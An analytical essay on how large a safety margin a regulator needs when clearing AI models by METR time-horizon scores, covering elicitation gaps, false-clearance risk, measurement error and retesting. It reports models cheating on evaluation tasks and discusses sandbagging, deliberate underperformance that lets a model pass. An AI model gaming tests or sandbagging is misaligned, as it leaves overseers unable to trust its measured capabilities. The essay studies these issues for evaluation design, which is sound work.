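On plausible but invented inputs, a regulator who accepts a 1% chance of a false clearance needs about a tenfold margin in time horizon. Under an eight-hour ceiling, only models measured at 48 minutes or less would pass. Using this margin means giving up roughly a year of frontier progress, and the margin would still be too small if somebody discovered a powerful new method after the test.

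### From a score to a decision

In their 2023 survey, Davidson and colleagues discussed a safety buffer. A developer would start protective measures at a capability level below the one it considers dangerous, so that later enhancements would not carry the model past the danger level. One way to create this buffer is to make the capability test easier to pass. Anthropic's first policy, for example, counted a task as passed if the model succeeded in 10% of its attempts.

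METR's 2024 protocol turns the same idea into a procedure. Evaluators run the model on the test tasks, combine the results into one score, adjust the score for later training and elicitation, and compare the adjusted score with a threshold. To produce the score, they sort tasks by how long a skilled person needs, with each level covering tasks four times as long as the level before. One of METR's examples looks like this:

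| Level | Time a person needs | Typical task | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1–4 minutes | Answer a very quick coding question | 1.00 |
| 1 | 4–15 minutes | Fix a small bug | 0.94 |
| 2 | 15–60 minutes | Repair a Linux server | 0.80 |
| 3 | 1–4 hours | Work out what a hidden function does from its outputs | 0.50 |
| 4 | 4–16 hours | Replicate a machine-learning paper | 0.10 |
| 5 | 16–64 hours | Find duplicate payments across currencies and time zones | 0 |
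| 6 | 64–256 hours | Write a worm that turns a network into a botnet | 0 |

Adding up the success rates gives L, here 3.34. The time horizon in hours is then

H = 4^L / 60

which comes to 1.7 hours. Raising L by 0.5 multiplies H by 4^0.5, or 2. If the same model succeeded at 60% of the day-long tasks instead of 10%, its horizon would therefore double to 3.4 hours. The sum can mislead when a model has an odd profile. A model that fails 30% of tasks lasting a few minutes but completes 20% of month-long ones would score 2.8 hours, and METR says evaluators should treat that score as a warning that something is wrong.

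METR offered only one threshold, which it called very conservative, and did not feel able to defend any others. If a model scores below one hour, METR considers it unlikely that keeping, using or releasing it, or training a successor with up to four times the effective compute, would pose more than a 0.1% risk of catastrophe. The 0.1% comes from an example in which each developer may impose less than a 1% risk of catastrophe over its lifetime, a tolerance that METR describes without recommending.

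The leading models no longer fall below that bound. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR's estimates rose from 40 minutes for OpenAI's o1 in December 2024 to three hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. A regulator who wants to allow such models has to calculate how far below the ceiling they must score.

### A margin counted in doublings

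METR has since replaced the sum over levels with a fitted curve and takes the horizon to be the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% success rate. Both methods express capability as a task length, so a regulator can measure the elicitation gap in doublings. If the measured horizon is M and the gap is g doublings, the reachable horizon is M × 2^g.

Nobody has measured the distribution of g. For illustration, suppose that g covers everything that the people with access can achieve within two years, and that it follows a bell curve with an average and standard deviation of one doubling. The spread includes measurement error, so g can be negative when luck raised a model's test score. An average of one doubling is not extreme, since METR doubted that a version of GPT-5 better suited to its scaffold would gain more than that.

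The margin m, in doublings, is then

m = μ + zσ

where μ is the average gap, σ is its standard deviation, and z is the number of standard deviations that leaves the accepted risk in the upper tail. With a ceiling of eight hours, the results are:

| Accepted risk of a false clearance | Margin in doublings | Margin as a factor | Highest score that passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 | 2 | 4 hours |
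| 5% | 2.64 | 6.3 | 77 minutes |
| 1% | 3.33 | 10 | 48 minutes |
| 0.1% | 4.09 | 17 | 28 minutes |

A regulator who subtracts only the expected gap will be wrong half the time about a model that scores exactly at the limit. The percentages all refer to a model at the limit. A model that scores well below it carries less risk.

When the accepted risk is low, the spread of the gap matters more than its average. Halving the average would raise the limit at 1% risk from 48 minutes to 68, while halving the standard deviation would raise it to 107. Evaluators would gain more by learning to predict each model's gap than by shrinking every gap by the same amount. They could collect the data for this by following cleared models for a year or two and recording how much each one's measured capability rose, as METR suggested for checking its own guidelines.

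METR made a comparable calculation in its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI model whose time horizon it measured at 2 hours 42 minutes in November 2025. To set an upper limit on what OpenAI might develop over the following six months, METR resampled its data many times, each time estimating both the model's horizon and the growth rate across OpenAI's earlier models. It then moved the starting point back 60 days, in case OpenAI was already using similar models internally, and took the 97.5th percentile of the projections, which was 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. After allowing for other ways of doing the calculation, METR settled on 20 hours, which it still considered too low to pose the dangers it was studying.

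An increase from 2 hours 42 minutes to 20 hours is a factor of 7.4, or 2.9 doublings. By coincidence, the illustrative calculation gives almost the same margin at the same 2.5% risk. METR was projecting new models as well as improvements to an old one, so its margin ought to be wider than one for elicitation alone. Its projection also excluded breakthroughs. By February, Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of 12 hours. The projection did not cover Anthropic's models, but within three months one of them was close to a figure METR had described as a worst case for OpenAI.

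### Many models and shared errors

A regulator will clear many models, and the chance of at least one mistake grows with each. If twenty models all score exactly at the limit for 5% risk and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one can exceed the ceiling is

1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 0.64

Keeping the chance of any mistake among the twenty at 5% would require a margin of 3.8 doublings, which would lower the highest passing score to about 34 minutes.

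The errors are unlikely to be independent. METR says its uncertainty about different models is highly correlated, because much of it comes from which tasks happen to be in the test. A better scaffold would also raise the performance of many models at once. If the errors were identical, the chance of any false clearance would stay at 5%, but when one occurred, all twenty models would be over the ceiling. The expected number of false clearances is one whether the errors are independent or identical.

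Shared errors are worse for a plan that uses some AIs to monitor others, because the monitors would have passed the same faulty test. But when errors are shared, discovering that one cleared model was underestimated is evidence that the others were too, and a regulator can retest them immediately.

### A new method after the test

The bell curve makes large surprises almost impossible. It puts the chance of a gap above five doublings at about 3 in 100,000, although DeepSeek's reasoning training and ARC Prize's change of harness both produced gains that nobody would have predicted from ordinary tuning. A more realistic calculation allows for a jump. Suppose there is a 10% chance that, within the two years, somebody finds a method worth three extra doublings. With the margin of 3.33 doublings, the risk becomes

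0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.75 ≈ 0.08

because a model at the limit has a 1% chance of exceeding the ceiling without the new method and a 75% chance with it. Getting back to 1% would take a margin of about 5.3 doublings, a factor of 39, and only models that score 12 minutes or less would pass.

The jump also makes mistakes likely to be worse. METR defends its use of a 95% confidence interval partly because a model that passes by luck is probably only just above the threshold. The first calculation supports this. At 1% risk, models that exceed the ceiling do so by a third of a doubling on average, giving a horizon of about 10 hours instead of eight. With the jump included, the average excess is about one doubling, giving a horizon of about 16 hours, so METR's argument holds for measurement errors but not for discoveries.

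The 10% chance and three doublings are guesses, and the margin depends heavily on them. If the new method were worth six doublings instead of three, the margin for a 1% risk would be 8.3 doublings. The highest passing score would then be a minute and a half, which would exclude GPT-4, a 2023 model that METR estimates could complete four-minute tasks.

The gap may also grow with model size. Davidson and colleagues found that larger models often benefit more from enhancements. For example, step-by-step prompting helped them more, and small versions of Toolformer struggled to learn to use tools at all. If that pattern continues, gaps measured on older models will underestimate the gap for models near the ceiling.

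### Errors in the measurement

The report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max shows how much of the spread comes from measurement error. METR's estimate was 162 minutes, with a 95% interval of 75 to 350. Each end of the interval is 1.1 doublings from the estimate, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.57 doublings. If the total standard deviation is 1 doubling, measurement error accounts for about a third of the variance, leaving a standard deviation of about 0.82 doublings for the gap itself.

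The whole interval lies below eight hours, so a rule based only on statistical error would clear this model under the eight-hour ceiling. With the assumed elicitation gap included, the chance that the model could exceed the ceiling is about 29%.

Other choices moved the estimate within that range. METR found seven broken or ambiguous tasks, and leaving them out raised the horizon to 3 hours 28 minutes. Its reviewers marked 14 of 385 runs as failures because the model had cheated, and counting those as successes gave about 3 hours 50 minutes. Making both changes gave about 5 hours 15 minutes, nearly double the published figure.

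In a March review of such choices, METR (2026) concluded that most reasonable alternatives would lower its recent estimates. Leaving out the public tasks cut Claude Opus 4.6's horizon from about 12 hours to about seven. Correcting for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people might cut it by about 30%, though METR could not rule out any reduction from zero to 60%. Doing better on easy tasks can also lower the estimate. When METR replaced every failure by Opus 4.6 on tasks shorter than 15 minutes with a success, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine because the fitted curve became steeper. A regulator using this method could therefore stop a model that did worse on the test than one it cleared.

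Measurement is hardest near the top of the test. After METR added new tasks in January 2026, its suite had only 31 estimated to take a person eight hours or more, and none that take more than 30 hours. Lee reports an interval of five to 66 hours for Opus 4.6, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.95 doublings from measurement alone. If the rest of the spread is unchanged, a ceiling high enough to let such a model through at 1% risk would need a margin of 3.9 doublings, a factor of 15. METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, has carried a notice since May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. One advantage of a wide margin is that it moves the decision down to scores the test can measure.

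#### When the score depends on how evaluators treat cheating

METR estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon at 11.3 hours, with an interval of 5 to 40 hours, under its standard rule of counting cheating as failure. Counting cheating as success raised the estimate to more than 270 hours. Excluding the cheating runs gave 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. That interval is so wide because excluding those runs removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks.

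Suppose the ceiling were 160 hours, about a month of work, with a tenfold margin. The limit would be 16 hours, so the model would pass under METR's standard rule and fail under the other two. The highest of the three figures is more than 4.5 doublings above the lowest, a wider gap than the margin. METR considered none of them robust. It used the long-term trend and other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, to judge that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art. If a regulator's test fails in this way, a margin can't help, because there is no agreed score to apply it to.

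#### Whether doublings are equal steps

Counting the margin in doublings assumes that each doubling is about equally hard to gain. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that this is false for short tasks. Between about two and 30 minutes, tasks that take people longer are hardly more difficult for AIs, so going from three minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. The 48-minute limit is above this range, but a small improvement could carry a model from the 12-minute limit to 30 minutes, so the 12-minute limit's margin of 5.3 doublings would protect about as well as one of four.

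Doublings of the time horizon may also become easier near human level. METR thinks there is a good argument that an artificial general intelligence would have an infinite time horizon, in which case horizons must at some point start growing faster than exponentially. A margin of a fixed number of doublings would then give less protection near human level, where the ceiling is most likely to be.

Estimates of how long the tasks take people are uncertain too. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, found that including this uncertainty widened the intervals for models' time horizons by 14%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would move every horizon up or down by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. A regulator could avoid much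 of this error by defining the ceiling as a score on a particular set of tasks, perhaps the score of a well-studied reference model, because a mistake in the human times would then shift the ceiling and the new model's result together.

#### The choice of 50%

A 50% success rate is a convention, and a misuser may accept a lower one. METR reports an 80% horizon of about 30 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The curve through that point and the 50% horizon implies a 10% success rate on tasks of about 39 hours, 14 times the model's 50% horizon. Lowering the pass mark from 50% to 10%, as Anthropic's first policy did, would therefore add almost four doublings of margin for this model. This figure is rough, since METR warns that the curve's two parameters cannot fit its top and bottom separately.

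Repeated attempts help less than you would expect from a 10% success rate. On tasks of about two hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at roughly a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Trying again would help only on the tasks with mixed results.

### What a margin costs

METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max compares two trends in time horizons, a long-run doubling time of about seven months and a more recent one of about four. At four months per doubling, a margin of 3.33 doublings gives up about 13 months of frontier progress, and at seven months it gives up nearly two years. Actual models show a similar gap. OpenAI's o1, from December 2024, would pass under the eight-hour ceiling, and the frontier exceeded eight hours about 14 months later, in about February 2026.

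While the ceiling is rising, as in the earlier stages of Plan A, the margin delays researchers' access to each level of capability by about a year. Once the ceiling stops rising, they never get the models that fall within the margin, unless evaluators learn enough about elicitation gaps to shrink it.

Those may be the models that alignment researchers need most. In a METR study from early 2025, when the best models had horizons of about an hour, experienced open-source programmers got little or no benefit from AI. More recent models seem far more useful. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026), Anthropic staff who used the company's most capable internal model told METR that it made them about 12 times as productive on average, twice the gain they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. These are informal self-reports,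 and the staff were mostly not doing alignment research. But if usefulness rises this steeply, a margin of 13 months could leave alignment researchers with models that help them very little.

Being stricter about ordinary errors adds fairly little to the margin. Cutting the accepted risk from 5% to 1% adds 0.7 doublings, or not quite three months, and cutting it again to 0.1% adds about three more months. Protecting against the new method in the earlier example adds almost two doublings, or eight months. If a false clearance is only five times as bad as a false stop, which justifies a risk of about 17%, models could score up to about two hours.

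Progress may be speeding up. METR found that Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast on a general capability index since October 2025 as they did before, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8. If the growth of time horizons sped up in the same proportion, 3.33 doublings would take about seven months instead of 13. The margin would then mean a shorter delay, but faster AI research might also uncover new elicitation methods sooner, which would widen the gap for a model already in use.

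### Separate margins for separate skills

A single time horizon hides very large differences between skills. METR found that the same models had similar horizons for mathematics and software, but horizons 40 to 100 times lower for computer tasks that depend on vision. It estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in a real kitchen. METR warns in its protocol that a model could be extraordinarily persuasive but poor at using a computer, and so be dangerous without crossing any threshold in its tests. METR wanted to replace its single score with a separate one for each dangerous skill.

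Judgment is another weak area. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes METR's November 2026 update, which added longer and more open-ended tasks. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of them useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments worse than people did. The update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports that the capabilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure.

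A regulator could set a separate margin for each skill. Hacking might need the 5.3 doublings, because its results are easy to check and training can therefore work quickly. Two or three might be enough for planning laboratory experiments. A low score for judgment is harder to interpret, since the skill may be hard for models or developers may not yet have found a good way to train it.

Using several margins makes mistakes more likely. With five skills, a 1% risk on each and independent errors, the chance that a model can exceed at least one limit is about 5%. The developer can't release the permitted skills without the others, because they all come from one set of weights, so whether the model passes depends on the skill with the least room to spare. A developer might train that skill out, but a little fine-tuning often restores an ability that training only hid.

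### Smaller margins with retesting

Davidson and colleagues thought developers could manage with a smaller buffer if they monitored how people use a model and cut off risky enhancements. Regular retesting also allows a smaller buffer, and the illustrative model gives a rough idea of how much smaller.

Suppose the elicitation gap builds up steadily over the two years, with its variance growing in proportion to time. If the regulator retests every three months and needs a month to withdraw a model, the margin has to cover four months. For a 1% risk in each four-month period, the margin falls from 3.33 doublings to about 1.7, and the highest passing score under the eight-hour ceiling rises from 48 minutes to about two and a half hours. About three quarters of the remaining variance comes from measurement error, which repeating the same tasks doesn't reduce. Because there are eight tests in two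 years, the risk over the whole period is higher than 1%.

Testing a model four times a year is affordable. METR designed its protocol to take less than a month and cost less than $2 million, so four tests would cost less than $8 million.

A new elicitation method that appears the day after a test could leave the model above the ceiling for four months. A smaller margin is reasonable only while the developer holds every copy of the weights.

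### The case for a small margin

Real work is harder than a benchmark, which suggests that the measured horizon already contains a margin. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), compares forecasts based on METR's chart with data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI, and finds that models complete much shorter tasks in those companies than the benchmarks suggest. The length of task that OpenAI's models could handle in real work at an 80% success rate also grew far more slowly between June and October than forecast. METR treats its benchmark results as rough upper limits on practical ability, and most of the alternative analyses it tried would lower its estimates.

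Evaluators can also gather some evidence that further elicitation would add little to a particular model's capabilities. If a developer's own team has worked for a month without drawing out much more, METR considers that moderately good evidence against huge gains elsewhere. Adding a wide margin to a ceiling already well below the danger level would count the same caution twice and take away the models that make the pause useful.

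Naam's figures are limited evidence for a small margin because they describe what employees got from the models in ordinary use, with the tools and habits they had at the time. Part of the difference between those results and the benchmarks could be an elicitation gap, which better tools would close. Even after a month's work, a good team may have missed a simple trick, as METR says, and progress in the field may make today's difficult improvements easy. The argument for a small margin is strongest for current misuse by people with ordinary skills, and it weakens the longer a model remains available.

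### The case that no margin is enough

Davidson and colleagues left open whether the total gain from post-training enhancements has an upper limit. If it does and the limit could be measured, a regulator could use it as the margin. Otherwise, the margin depends on assumptions about how likely and how large future discoveries are, and equally defensible assumptions in the examples above gave ceilings ranging from a minute and a half to 48 minutes. More careful statistics won't settle which assumptions are right, because there have been too few large jumps to estimate how often they happen.

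Sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms, is a separate problem. A model that scores 10 minutes when it could manage 30 hours passes with a safety margin of either 10 or 39 times. A margin measured from the score protects only against gains unrelated to how the model behaves in the test, so evaluators have to rule out sandbagging by other means before they apply one.

Both objections are decisive for published weights, which nobody can withdraw. A margin wide enough for every later discovery would rule out almost any model worth publishing. The objections are less serious while the developer keeps the weights secure and retests the model. On the illustrative figures, a regulator with an eight-hour ceiling would then stop models that score above about two and a half hours. It would treat any sign of theft as a reason to assume that the model has already passed the ceiling.
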